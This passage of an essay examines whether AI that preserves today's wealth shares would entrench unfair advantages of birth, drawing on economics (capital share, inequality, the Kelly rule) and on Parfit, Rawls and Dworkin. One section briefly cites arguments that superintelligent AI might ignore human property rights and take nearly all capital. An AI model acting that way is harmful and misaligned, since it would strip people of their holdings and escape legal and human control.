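where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and c is a constant. Suppose capital now receives 40% of all income, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to 6%. If σ is 2, it rises to 68%, and a thousandfold increase would take it to 95%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They expect this to change once robots can build and run other robots without human help.

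As wages become a smaller part of income, income comes to be distributed more like capital. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorest half own 1%. The Gini coefficient for shares is above 0.9. Poorer people hold most of their wealth in other assets, especially houses, which *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes as badly suited to an automated economy.

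Trammell and Patel give four conditions under which inequality would stop growing after full automation.

1. Everyone faces the same tax rate.
2. Nobody's wealth suffers sudden shocks.
3. Everyone saves the same fraction of their income.
4. Everyone earns the same return.

They suggest that even then the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

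### Why the gaps could keep growing

Trammell and Patel expect the conditions on saving and returns to fail. Small differences in saving matter more when returns are high. For example, if two people start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 90% of her returns while the other reinvests 80%, the gap between them widens faster when returns are higher.

| Yearly return | The thriftier person's lead after 100 years |
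|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 5.5 times |
| 100% | 223 times |

Rich people also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can afford better advice and some investments are open only to them. The fraction of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. But by June 2026, Trammell was less worried. He told Patel that most of the market is still open to ordinary investors, that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public soon, and that he expected investing in everything to become easier.

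Luck can also concentrate wealth, as it did among the 1,024 equally skilled investors who tossed coins. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) bases its model on this kind of random growth, an idea it takes from work on automation and inequality by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo.

How much risk people take matters too. Those investors gained 50% on heads and lost 40% on tails. Someone who stakes everything on such a toss each year loses 10% over one head and one tail, since 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. Someone who stakes a quarter of her wealth gains 1.25%, since 1.125 × 0.9 is 1.0125. The *Kelly rule* is to stake the share that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which here is a quarter. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

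They conclude that the earth will belong to those who start out richest, are most patient, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continue the same way. Only starting out rich is plainly an advantage of birth or past luck. But a person with no capital and no wage has nothing to save or invest, so the other three help only people who already own something.

### Countries and generations that can no longer catch up

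Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries having labour they were not using well, which machines and methods from abroad could quickly make more productive. If robots can do the same work anywhere, cheap labour no longer attracts investment, and countries' relative incomes per person will stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

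Without catch-up growth, a poor country that might otherwise have closed the gap with rich countries in a century would be just as far behind in a thousand years. Where someone's distant ancestor was born would then matter as much as it does now.

Natural resources would probably do little to change this, since they bring in only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half in South Africa.

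A poor country could instead buy shares in the world economy before the transition. Trammell told Patel that such countries should start now, through a national fund or subsidies for their citizens. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, added that freely available AI models might let some of them skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking. A fund would be more likely to protect a country's position than to improve it, because a country with little capital can buy only a small number of shares.

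Young people today catch up with their elders by earning wages, saving some of the money and eventually owning most of the capital. Without wages, they would depend on gifts and bequests. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which people alive at the transition invest for a thousand years, and even those with modest savings become enormously richer than anyone born later who lives on a basic income. In that world, being born early might be the greatest advantage of birth.

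### A society without newcomers

Rudolf Laine reaches a similar conclusion in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* by asking what money can buy. At present, talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had billions of dollars to spend, yet SpaceX did far better. Laine thinks SpaceX had better people, whom a rich rival could not easily identify or hire.

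AI would change this because software can be copied. Today many employers compete for one brilliant researcher, but anyone could run as many copies of a brilliant AI as they could pay for. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, while people without money would have little to offer. Laine thinks AI would eventually weaken all the usual ways for outsiders to rise, including business, science, ideas and politics, though politics perhaps least. Society could become static, making today's differences in power permanent. The Intelligence Curse, a later series of essays, revises the argument but keeps this conclusion.

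He also expects countries to admit fewer immigrants, because the main economic reason to admit them is the work they do. The world could then resemble a caste system based on country of birth.

One reader objected that small companies often beat much richer ones even now. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had far more money and data than OpenAI, but OpenAI got ahead of it for a time. This is good evidence that money does not decide everything today, but it tells us less about a world with full automation, because OpenAI succeeded partly by hiring talented people, and Laine's argument is about what happens when anyone can buy talent.

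### Preserving shares is different from leaving markets alone

Christiano's conclusion differs from Trammell and Patel's. If AI preserves shares, as in Christiano's conclusion, someone who owns a tenth of everything continues to own a tenth, whereas if people are free to save and invest as they like, as in Trammell and Patel's, that person may end up owning nearly everything or almost nothing. Christiano's own model also allows for such changes, because people who do not reinvest lose their shares to people who do. Shares in the model stop changing only when the most patient people hold nearly everything.

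In the ten-person world, the richest person begins with 75% of the wealth and the poorest five have 2% between them. Suppose returns are 20% a year, the richest reinvests 90% of them, and everyone else reinvests 80%. After a hundred years, the richest has 94% and the poorest five together have less than 0.5%. If shares were strictly preserved, they would still be 75% and 2%. So preserving today's unequal division could lead to much less inequality than leaving the market alone, and someone who cares only about the size of the gaps should prefer it.

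Preserving shares would require taking wealth from people whose shares were growing and giving it to people whose shares were shrinking. This would sometimes be hard to defend. If a woman spent half her fortune on a palace, a strict rule would make other people restore her share, in effect paying for the palace. A more sensible rule would let people spend or give away what they have and cancel only the differences that come from unequal returns. That would be closer to Christiano's idea of influence that people can use for whatever they want, but it would allow shares to diverge.

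A market also gives poorer people some chance to rise. One of the poorest five starts with 0.4 units, and the richest person starts with 75. If she reinvested 90% and he reinvested 80%, she would overtake him after about 306 years. Under strict preservation she never would, however much she saved. A free market could therefore produce larger gaps, while preserved shares would keep each family closer to where it began. Someone who objects to the influence of birth itself has reason to dislike both.

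### Whether machines will replace all paid work

The argument so far depends on wages becoming unimportant. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht calls an economy in which labour earns nothing a knife-edge case. He sees two ways to get there. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people have even a comparative advantage, or capital could grow faster than labour forever.

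Capital can keep growing only while its return covers what savers demand for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year, plus the value machines lose through wear and obsolescence. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year, so they would have to earn about 35% a year to justify buying more. If returns eventually fell below that level, capital's share of income might settle at 60% or 70% instead of approaching 100%.

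That would slow the loss of mobility, but how much depends on the wages that remain. In the example, wages initially make up 69% of the two households' combined income. The table shows how lower wages alone would change the eightfold gap.

| Labour's share of income at the start | Ratio of wealth after 30 years |
|---|---|
| 69% | 3.0 |
| 30% | 5.7 |
| 5% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 8 |

An advantage can become very persistent even if wages don't disappear. In the equilibrium of Albrecht's model, capital stops growing and people spend their wages and returns instead of adding to their wealth, so the existing wealth gap can remain.

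Some work may survive because customers want a human to do it. Imas described an experiment to Patel in which people offered real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print by a human than for one by an AI. When they learned that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but the same amount for the AI print. Imas suggested that people were paying for a connection with the artist, and that they may feel the same about doctors and teachers.

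Trammell takes this possibility seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He shows how labour's share could rise even if people have only a mild preference for human work. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work she consumes. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can. Let L stay at 1 and let prices reflect what one more unit of each is worth to her. When K is 1, she spends 9% of her budget on human work. When K is 5, she spends 52%, and when K is 10, she spends 99%. By then she has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing.

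Trammell still doubts that this will happen, because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and tents, they would spend nearly everything on singers, but people bought cars and telephones instead. Human services also take time to enjoy, and an evening at a concert means giving up more as the alternatives improve. Even if labour's share stayed high, most of it might go to a few famous performers, which would do little for everyone else.

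Two replies concern jobs and wages more than shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports an argument that many jobs will survive because they are not worth automating. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Both may be right, and that would be good for workers' living standards. But jobs too unimportant to automate are unlikely to bring in much of the world's income, and a worker whose pay doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold has a much smaller share than before.

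In a thought experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), the economist Garett Jones imagines capital becoming so plentiful that, like air, it has no price and earns its owners nothing. Owning more capital would then bring no advantage, though land, energy and anything else in limited supply would still have a price.

Whether an advantage of birth becomes permanent therefore depends largely on how far automation goes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that if human thinking remains essential, AI raises inequality for a while before it declines towards its earlier level. If AI can replace human thinking entirely, physical capital becomes the main constraint on growth and inequality rises. The objection to preserved shares is strong only if full replacement is possible, although a long period of very low wages would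 come close to that case.

### New bottlenecks

Even if machines replace workers, today's owners of capital may not own what becomes valuable. If intelligence is cheap, the scarce things might be chip factories, electricity or rare minerals, and someone whose wealth is in office buildings could lose most of it. Earlier technologies ruined many established fortunes in this way.

In response to a version of this objection, Laine argued that chip factories and power stations are capital too. A new bottleneck moves wealth from one owner to another, and people without valuable property gain only if they happen to own land or minerals nobody wanted before. Such changes could make the baseline less like today's distribution, but it would depend no less on luck, since few people could have known which assets to hold. Once the changes stopped, the new owners' advantages could last just as long.

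### Politics and property rights

Voters might refuse to accept permanent inequality. Astral Codex Ten calls government intervention fairly likely, since people who tolerate large fortunes for the sake of economic growth may be less patient with rich people who never die and never work. *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives another reason to expect intervention. If people no longer produce much, governments need not worry that taxes will discourage hard work.

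Capital can leave, however. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes, so he puts all new investment in the other. He would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about a decade if returns were 5%, but in less than a year if they were 100%. Governments would therefore have to cooperate, and a country that attracted enough capital might grow too powerful for the others to pressure.

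Laine doubts that governments would want to redistribute at all. Modern states have educated and looked after their citizens partly because they needed skilled workers and loyal soldiers. If machines did both jobs, states would lose that motive, and strikes would lose their force. He also cites the history *The Great Leveler*, in which Walter Scheidel found that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague.

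Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some power because technology may let many of them do great damage, and a society could perhaps turn that capacity into a safer form of leverage. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit calls this unconvincing. Engineered diseases threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and a state that feared its citizens would have reason to control them more tightly. He seems right that the capacity for violence is a poor foundation for democracy. Elections and laws look more promising, but only if people use them to settle the question while they still have other kinds of power.

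The most sweeping objection is that property rights may not last. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists assumptions they leave unstated, including that people remain the main owners of capital and that others respect property on any scale. It quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a legal claim against a superintelligent AI to waving an index card at the sea. The technology analyst Ben Thompson also finds it odd, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, to imagine such capable machines still obeying the property law of 2025. Kulveit expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because AI systems would know more than human investors about which new assets to buy.

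These are strong reasons to doubt that today's owners will keep their shares by default, but they are weaker replies to the objection about unearned advantages, which concerns AI that does preserve shares. If developers built systems to respect human property and the systems worked, they would protect property rights better than any court or army has, using the same abilities that could have destroyed those rights. If property rights did fail, whoever controlled the AI systems at that moment would decide who got what, and people who own little today would have no obvious reason to expect more from them.

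## Whether permanence and scale make the unfairness worse

If AI preserves present shares and the economy grows a millionfold, a woman who starts with $1,000 because she was born in a poor country ends up with a billion dollars. She and her descendants may keep that much forever. It isn't obvious that she has much to complain about.

How much a smaller share matters depends on what a person wants a larger one for. Resources buy consumption, which includes comfort, health and perhaps a longer life. They also buy status, and control over the future, including which laws hold, which kinds of minds people create and what happens to distant galaxies. Growth can give everyone more consumption, but it can't give everyone a higher rank or a larger fraction of the control.

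### What growth does to an eightfold gap

If one person has 8 units of resources and another has 1, millionfold growth leaves them with 8 million and 1 million. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount. On that assumption, the welfare gap between the two is ln(8), or about 2.08, both before and after the growth. Each person gains ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, which is more than six times the gap.

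Other assumptions give very different results.

| Welfare from x units | Gap before | Gap after | Poorer person's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/x | 0.875 | 0.000000875 | almost 1 |
| ln(x) | 2.08 | 2.08 | 13.8 |
| Square root of x | 1.83 | 1,828 | 999 |
| x | 7 | 7,000,000 | 999,999 |

If welfare is proportional to resources, as in the last row, the gap grows a millionfold. Proportionality is implausible for comfort, since half a planet would serve most personal purposes about as well as a whole one. It is more plausible for length of life, if twice the energy could keep someone alive for twice as long. It is quite plausible for some people's aims. Someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible, or protect as many wild planets as possible, can do about eight times as much with eight times the resources.

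The logarithmic case also supports preserving present shares less than it first appears to. If the two people divided their 9 units equally, the poorer one would gain 1.50 in welfare and the richer one would lose 0.58, a net gain of about 0.93. The net gain from dividing equally would be the same if growth had raised the total to 9 million units and left their shares unchanged. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare would therefore have as much reason to equalize after the growth as before.

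### Having enough

The conclusion that the gap matters less in a rich world requires the premise that a given benefit matters less when it goes to someone already well off. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, calls this the *Priority View*, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares it to breathing at high altitude. People higher up find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. Similarly, a poor person's claim to help depends on how badly off she is, and having rich neighbours doesn't strengthen it. On this view, the person with a million units has a weaker claim than she had with one unit, but still has one.

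Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that what matters is whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would make no moral difference whether some had more. Suppose ten people each need five doses of a medicine to survive, and only forty doses exist. If the doses are divided equally, all ten people die, while giving five doses each to eight people saves eight lives.

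Roger Crisp, who also thinks that what matters is having enough, imagines that we can give fine wine either to some rich people or to some even richer ones. If each person would benefit equally, he sees no reason to favour the less rich group. In a world where everyone is at least that rich, complaining about an eightfold gap in consumption would be like complaining about who gets the wine.

It is hard to say how much is enough, though. Crisp sets the threshold where a compassionate and impartial observer would stop giving people's interests special weight, and he puts it above the point where people's needs are met. If some people lived for ten thousand years, such an observer might well pity those who died at two hundred, even though that seems like plenty today.

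A simpler problem with the reply from abundance is that some people own nothing or owe more than they own. Even millionfold growth at constant shares would do nothing for them unless someone gave them an income. The reply therefore depends on transfers that preserving shares does not itself provide.

People who object to the gap even when everyone has plenty also have to answer what Parfit calls the *Levelling Down Objection*. Suppose a disaster destroyed seven million of the richer person's units and none of the poorer person's one million. The two would then be equal, but the richer person would be worse off and the poorer person no better off. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the disaster made things better in one way, and many people can't believe that.

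Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, challenges a principle that seems to lie behind the objection, roughly that one outcome can't be worse than another unless it is worse for somebody. He has often used the example of a world in which the wicked flourish more than saints. This seems bad in one way, even though making the wicked less happy would help nobody. He may be right about the principle, but the example is convincing in large part because the wicked don't deserve to flourish more, and the richer person here has done nothing wicked.

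Parfit describes an easier way to avoid welcoming the disaster. *Telic* egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, while *deontic* egalitarians object to it as an injustice, which requires that somebody did something wrong. A deontic egalitarian can hold that people should remove an inequality only when doing so helps those who have less.

The reply from abundance therefore works well for consumption, provided that everyone gets a decent amount, but it does little about status. Fred Hirsch pointed out in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that some goods, such as the house with the best view in town, don't become more plentiful as a society gets richer. A buyer with eight times her neighbour's money will still outbid him for that house after both become a million times richer. But people also gain standing as singers, chess players and parents, and wealth might count for less once nobody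 works for a living, so the loss of status seems real but fairly small.

### Control as a fixed total

If control is proportional to wealth in the ten-person world, the richest person has 75% of the control and each of the poorest five has 0.4%. The ten shares have to add up to 100%, so no amount of growth can raise them all.

If the richest person's holdings vanished, everyone else's share of control would rise fourfold, to 23% for each of the next four people and 1.6% for each of the poorest five. The Levelling Down Objection relies on nobody gaining, so it doesn't apply to a complaint about shares of control.

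The objection that control is a fixed total only because of how we have defined it is fair when a person cares only about what she makes herself. A woman who likes to build gardens can build a million times as many after the growth, and she may not care what fraction of the world's gardens are hers. But the result of an election, a lawsuit or an auction of star systems depends on how much she has compared with her rivals. She may also care about what other people do. If she thinks it is a terrible wrong to create minds that suffer, her gardens are no consolation when the richest person fills almost 190 times as much space with such minds. Growth then makes the future worse by her standards, because it multiplies the number of suffering minds and she has no power to stop it.

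### The limited space of politics

Rawls saw a similar limit in politics. In a 1981 lecture, *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, he distinguished a liberty from its *worth*, or how useful it is to the person who has it. Rich and poor people may have the same freedom to travel, but the rich can do more with it. Rawls accepted unequal worth for most liberties, provided that the inequality left the poor with more means than they would otherwise have. But he held that political liberties, such as voting and running for office, must be worth roughly the same to everyone.

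One of his reasons is that the political process has "limited space". Rich citizens who pool their resources can crowd poorer ones out of politics, whereas rich travellers don't usually stop poor ones from travelling. Making everyone a million times richer would not create more seats in a parliament or give voters more hours in the day.

Some evidence suggests that this crowding out already happens. The political scientists Larry Bartels and Martin Gilens found that American senators' votes and federal policy match the preferences of affluent citizens more closely than those of everyone else. The rich and the middle class agree on most issues, so the difference appears where they disagree, which could include how to divide up outer space.

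The reply from abundance describes a world in which everyone has a good income and a few people own nearly everything. This is much like what Rawls later called welfare-state capitalism. He considered it unjust, mainly because it doesn't try to keep political liberties equally valuable.

However, Rawls's argument doesn't cover all control over the future. He refuses to guarantee that every liberty will be worth the same to everyone, and his example is religion. Some believers think they must build magnificent cathedrals, while others need very little. Making religious liberty equally useful to both would mean giving the cathedral builders more, which he expects would cause bitter conflict. Like the cathedral builders, someone who wants to fill a galaxy with monuments has no claim to the resources under his argument. It does support her claim to an equal say in the rules that bind everyone,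 such as those on who may settle a galaxy and what settlers may do to the beings who live there.

A defender of preserved shares could therefore offer to leave property alone and keep it out of politics. Rawls suggests keeping political parties independent of large private fortunes and having the public pay much of the cost of elections. If this worked in the ten-person world, each person would have a tenth of the political influence, and the richest would still own 75% of everything. But Rawls isn't sure that even the inequalities allowed by the difference principle are small enough to be safe, and he expects societies to find suitable arrangements by trial and error. Trial and error is harder when people who benefit from a failed arrangement will always have 75% of the resources.

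### Power that nobody abuses

Relational egalitarians such as Anderson object to very unequal power even if nobody abuses it. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) uses the example of a slave with a kind master. The master leaves the slave alone, but he could interfere whenever he liked, so the slave must take care to stay in his favour. The poorest of the ten might likewise live comfortably but still be at the mercy of the richest.

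Arneson (2014) doubts that equal social relations are valuable in themselves, and thinks people who say they are still have to explain which social inequalities are bad in themselves and why. But one can worry about unequal power whether or not Arneson is right. Parfit lists putting some people in the power of others as one of inequality's bad effects. Such effects are reasons against inequality even for someone who doesn't value equality in itself.

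Whether preserved shares would have this effect depends partly on military technology. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events in this century could shape the very long run, discusses *defense-dominance*, in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it. If star systems are much easier to hold than to conquer, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely, and the first allocation would matter enormously. If anyone could claim the stars they reached first, the stars would go to the groups with the most power at the time, and in an auction they would go to the richest.

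Yet defense-dominance would also protect small owners from large ones, so a permanent division could involve little domination. At the extreme, it would resemble what Parfit calls the Divided World, where half the people have a welfare level of 100, the other half have 200, and neither half knows that the other exists, so the richer half cannot dominate the poorer. The argument from domination is much stronger for people who share a planet, a market or a legal system.

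### Whose morals would count for more

Unequal control would matter less if rich and poor people wanted the same kind of future. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared answers to 40 survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, where the high-income West pulled away from the rest of the world. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% in the first surveys to 18% in the most recent, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. The gaps on the values that diverged most stopped widening in the later surveys. Countries with similar incomes per head held similar values throughout the period.

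Suppose two populations of equal size answered a question about the importance of obedience as Australians and Pakistanis most recently did, and the first owned sixteen times as much per person, roughly the wealth gap between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa. About 34% of the combined population would consider obedience important if everyone counted equally, but weighting people by wealth lowers the figure to about 20%, close to that of the richer population alone.

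Readers who share the Australian view may not mind. But people in rich countries do not give the more generous answer to every moral question. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (*Universalism*, 2025) asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide a hypothetical $1,000 between a stranger and someone closer to them, such as a relative, a neighbour or a compatriot. On average, strangers received about 26% in China, India and Israel and 46% in Ethiopia. People in richer countries tended to give strangers slightly less. Weighting by wealth would therefore favour tolerance of divorce but not impartiality towards strangers, which seems at least as relevant to deciding how to use a galaxy.

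National averages are only a rough guide to what the owners of wealth want, because a small minority owns most wealth and ordinary surveys reach few of them. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports on a study of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70% of the countries, more educated people were significantly closer to American values, but the study did not find the same pattern for income or social status. A rich landowner in a poor country may therefore be no more Western in outlook than her tenants. *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale* (Rigoli, 2025) also finds that people in poor countries disagree more among themselves on some subjects, so no single outlook would lose influence.

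Preserving shares of influence does not by itself freeze anyone's values. In the first surveys, Australians leaned towards seeing divorce as unjustifiable, and they now clearly lean the other way. If AI had fixed shares in 1981, Australians could still have changed their minds and used their share to support their new views.

The danger is that values might become fixed along with shares of influence. Forethought describes several ways this could happen. People who don't die could keep both their power and their opinions, and people who design new minds could give those minds their own values. Some might alter themselves so that no evidence could change their beliefs. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works like this too, a world where the same people hold the same shares forever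 could lose much of it.

### Why duration might matter

The longer shares are preserved, the more both the unfairness and the benefits add up, so duration makes the choice matter more without showing that preserving shares is worse on balance. One could hold that if it is unfair for someone to have a small share this year, it is unfair again next year, and a million years of this are a million times as bad as one, especially if people not yet born will suffer from a division they had no part in. But the poorer person also enjoys her million units every year.

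How unfairness accumulates over time also depends on whether we compare people year by year or over their whole lives, a question Parfit raises about equality in general. If we should compare whole lives, two people who live for a million years have only one inequality between them, though a very large one.

A more convincing account is that permanence makes the unfairness worse by stopping people from correcting mistakes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people will conclude, after another century of thought, that the baseline was badly unfair. The expected duration of the unfairness is 30 years if they can then correct it, but 300,000 years if they can't and the arrangement lasts a million years. A correctable arrangement can provide almost as much abundance as a permanent one, so this is a reason against permanence in particular.

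The unfairness might never be corrected, even if correcting it remains physically possible. Forethought counts a society as locked in, for practical purposes, if those in power could change it but never will. It also describes how a weak hold on power could become permanent through *lock-in escape velocity*: a government secures itself for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure the next forty.

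In a hypothetical example, a government with a 10% risk of losing power in every period would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods and would almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, the government would have an 81% chance of lasting forever. The possibility of falling risk is a serious problem for Christiano's suggestion of keeping shares steady only for a while, because the largest owners would have a strong incentive to use that time to protect their position, and the most resources for doing so.

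Permanence also means that people can never change places. Suppose the ten people rotated, so that over ten periods each spent one at the top, four in the middle and five at the bottom. At any moment the division would be as unequal as before, but everyone's average share would be a tenth. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie used the example of a society where lords and peasants regularly swap places to argue that such equality over whole lives isn't enough. Even so, most people would prefer that society to one where lords and peasants never swap.

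People don't actually take turns in high and low positions, but even a modest chance of rising affects how they see each other. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* that an American servant could become a master at any time, and was therefore not a different kind of man from his employer. Fixed shares of influence would end that chance for everyone. Extra consumption would be poor compensation, because people would lose their standing with one another. The loss would probably be smaller, though, if machines did the serving.

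### One wrong with long effects

An opponent can grant that the starting division is unfair but insist that it is a single wrong, however long its effects last. A thief who steals a field commits one theft, even if his descendants farm it for a thousand years. Deontic egalitarianism seems to support this objection, since on that view, as Parfit explains, the injustice lies in how somebody produced the inequality, and that happened at one time.

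Parfit says there is no injustice in the Divided World because nobody deliberately produced "or maintained" its inequality. Share-preserving AI would maintain an inequality by design. People who could amend the system and chose not to would be responsible for the result, even if someone else committed the original wrong.

That responsibility would end if the shares became impossible to change. Parfit quotes Rawls's remark that the question of justice does not arise when a situation is unalterable. The inequality would then be a misfortune, and all the injustice would lie with the people who had made it unalterable. Even if they committed only one wrong, its permanence would make it more serious, just as a single act that poisons a well for a century is much worse than one that poisons it for a day.

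The passage of time can also weaken old claims. In "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), Jeremy Waldron argued that rights to property depend on circumstances. A group may own a waterhole while there is water for everyone, but in a drought it must let others drink. The same change can supersede an injustice, because people who once stole access to a waterhole may now have a right to share it. This argument helps present owners whose property has an unjust history, but it also counts against permanent shares, because a large enough change in the world might end even a just owner's rights.

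The best reason to accept permanence is stability. People who know what they will own can plan, and groups that feel secure in their shares have less reason to fight. Forethought thinks countries might want their AI systems to enforce treaties between them because this could prevent wars. It also notes that leaving the future open can seem reckless if a fascist regime might take over later. Fixed shares would be much better than a dictatorship if those were the only options.

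But most of these benefits come from stable rules, which can still change people's shares in predictable ways. People already plan around inheritance taxes, for example. An agreement to keep shares steady for fifty years and then reconsider them could prevent nearly as much fighting as a permanent one, as long as the largest owners could not use that time to block changes.

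## Other ways to set the starting shares

Someone who rejects present shares as a baseline still has to choose another. Equal shares are the obvious choice, but Dworkin's and Rawls's theories suggest different rules, and a compromise could mix equal and present shares. These options differ in how much arbitrary advantage they remove and in their drawbacks.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* compares theories by imagining a world where people differ only in their preferences, their abilities and how much land they hold. Rawls would correct for all three, Dworkin for ability and land, and the libertarians Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne only for land. Nozick would correct for none, except where someone had acquired land unjustly. Ability would matter much less if AI did the work, so these philosophers would have less to disagree about.

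### Equal shares per person

In the ten-person world, equal division gives each person 10%. This removes every advantage of birthplace, parents and market luck. It also removes differences that most luck egalitarians would keep, such as the extra money Claire saved by being thrifty. The richest person's share would fall from 75% to 10%, and he has the most power to resist. This is one reason people defend present shares as a way to avoid conflict.

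A narrower version would equalize only what nobody made. Brown's *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation* discusses the principle that every person on Earth is entitled to an equal share of the monetary value of its natural resources. Extending that principle to space would make shares nearly equal without taking anyone's present property. Suppose everything people own today comes to 1% of what civilization will eventually control, and the rest is unclaimed matter and energy. If people keep what they own and divide the rest equally, the richest of the ten will have 10.65% of the total, and each of the poorest five will have 9.9%.

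Equal shares per person also require a rule about who counts as a person. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that if software minds could vote, their owners could gain votes by copying them. They describe a remedy that would give votes only to an initial population and make each voter split his vote with any child or copy he creates. If shares of influence worked this way, an only child would inherit much more than a child with nine siblings, so after one generation a person's parents would again determine his share.

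### Dworkin's auction and insurance

Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who want to divide an uninhabited island's resources fairly. He proposed an *envy test*, which a division passes if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Identical bundles pass, but he thought passing was not enough. If someone traded everything on the island for claret and plovers' eggs and handed out equal portions, a survivor who hated both would have a fair complaint, even though she envied nobody.

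He therefore added an auction.

1. Every survivor receives the same number of tokens.
2. An auctioneer divides the resources into lots and proposes a price for each.
3. The survivors say which lots they would buy at those prices.
4. If any lot has no buyer or several, the auctioneer changes the prices and asks again.
5. The auction ends when every lot has exactly one buyer.

Nobody has reason to envy anyone else's bundle, because they could have bought it themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 tokens to spend on a star system near Earth and two distant galaxies. Ana wants neighbours, while Ben wants to build on an enormous scale and doesn't mind waiting. If the star system costs 100 tokens and each galaxy costs 50, Ana buys the system and Ben buys both galaxies. Neither would swap, but Ben controls far more of the universe. The auction is a good way to share out things people want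 for themselves, but it doesn't help Ana if she objects to what Ben builds, because the envy test depends only on whether she would like to have his galaxies.

An auction would also have helped Tunde, because he could have used his tokens to bid for shares in Claire's company. Dworkin held that people may keep the winnings from a gamble if others could have taken it at the same odds.

Nobody can auction good eyesight, and a person born blind cannot insure against blindness afterwards. For such cases Dworkin proposed *hypothetical insurance*, which Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) explains. We ask how much cover the average member of society would have bought if nobody knew who had the condition. The state then collects the premiums and pays benefits to people with the condition. The blind person never chose this cover, so the scheme doesn't turn her brute luck into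 option luck, but Dworkin thought it was as close as we could get.

The same method could cover being born in a poor country or to parents without property, although Dworkin designed it for a single society. Suppose people have an even chance of starting with 8 units or with 1, and administration uses up a fifth of every premium. If p is the premium that the lucky pay, and welfare rises with the logarithm of what a person has, they would choose p to maximize

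½ ln(8 − p) + ½ ln(1 + 0.8p).

The best premium is 3.375, which leaves the lucky with 4.625 units and the unlucky with 3.7. The lucky then have 1.25 times as much as the unlucky, down from eight times. If administration cost nothing, people would insure fully and everyone would have 4.5.

The result depends on how welfare is assumed to rise with resources. A person who valued resources in strict proportion to their amount, because she wanted to protect as many wild planets as possible, would buy no insurance, since the administrative cost would lower the average amount she could expect. So hypothetical insurance supports nearly equal shares for people who mainly want a good life, but much less redistribution if most people have unlimited ambitions.

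One advantage of the method is that it limits what the better-off must pay. In Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Andrew Williams argues that people who give priority to the worse off struggle to say how much redress justice requires without imposing unreasonable burdens on others. Insurance suggests an amount, based on what people would have been willing to pay themselves.

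### A difference principle for influence

Rawls's difference principle allows an inequality only if it benefits the worst off. Shares of influence have a fixed total, so the smallest share is largest when all shares are equal. The principle therefore requires exactly equal shares of influence.

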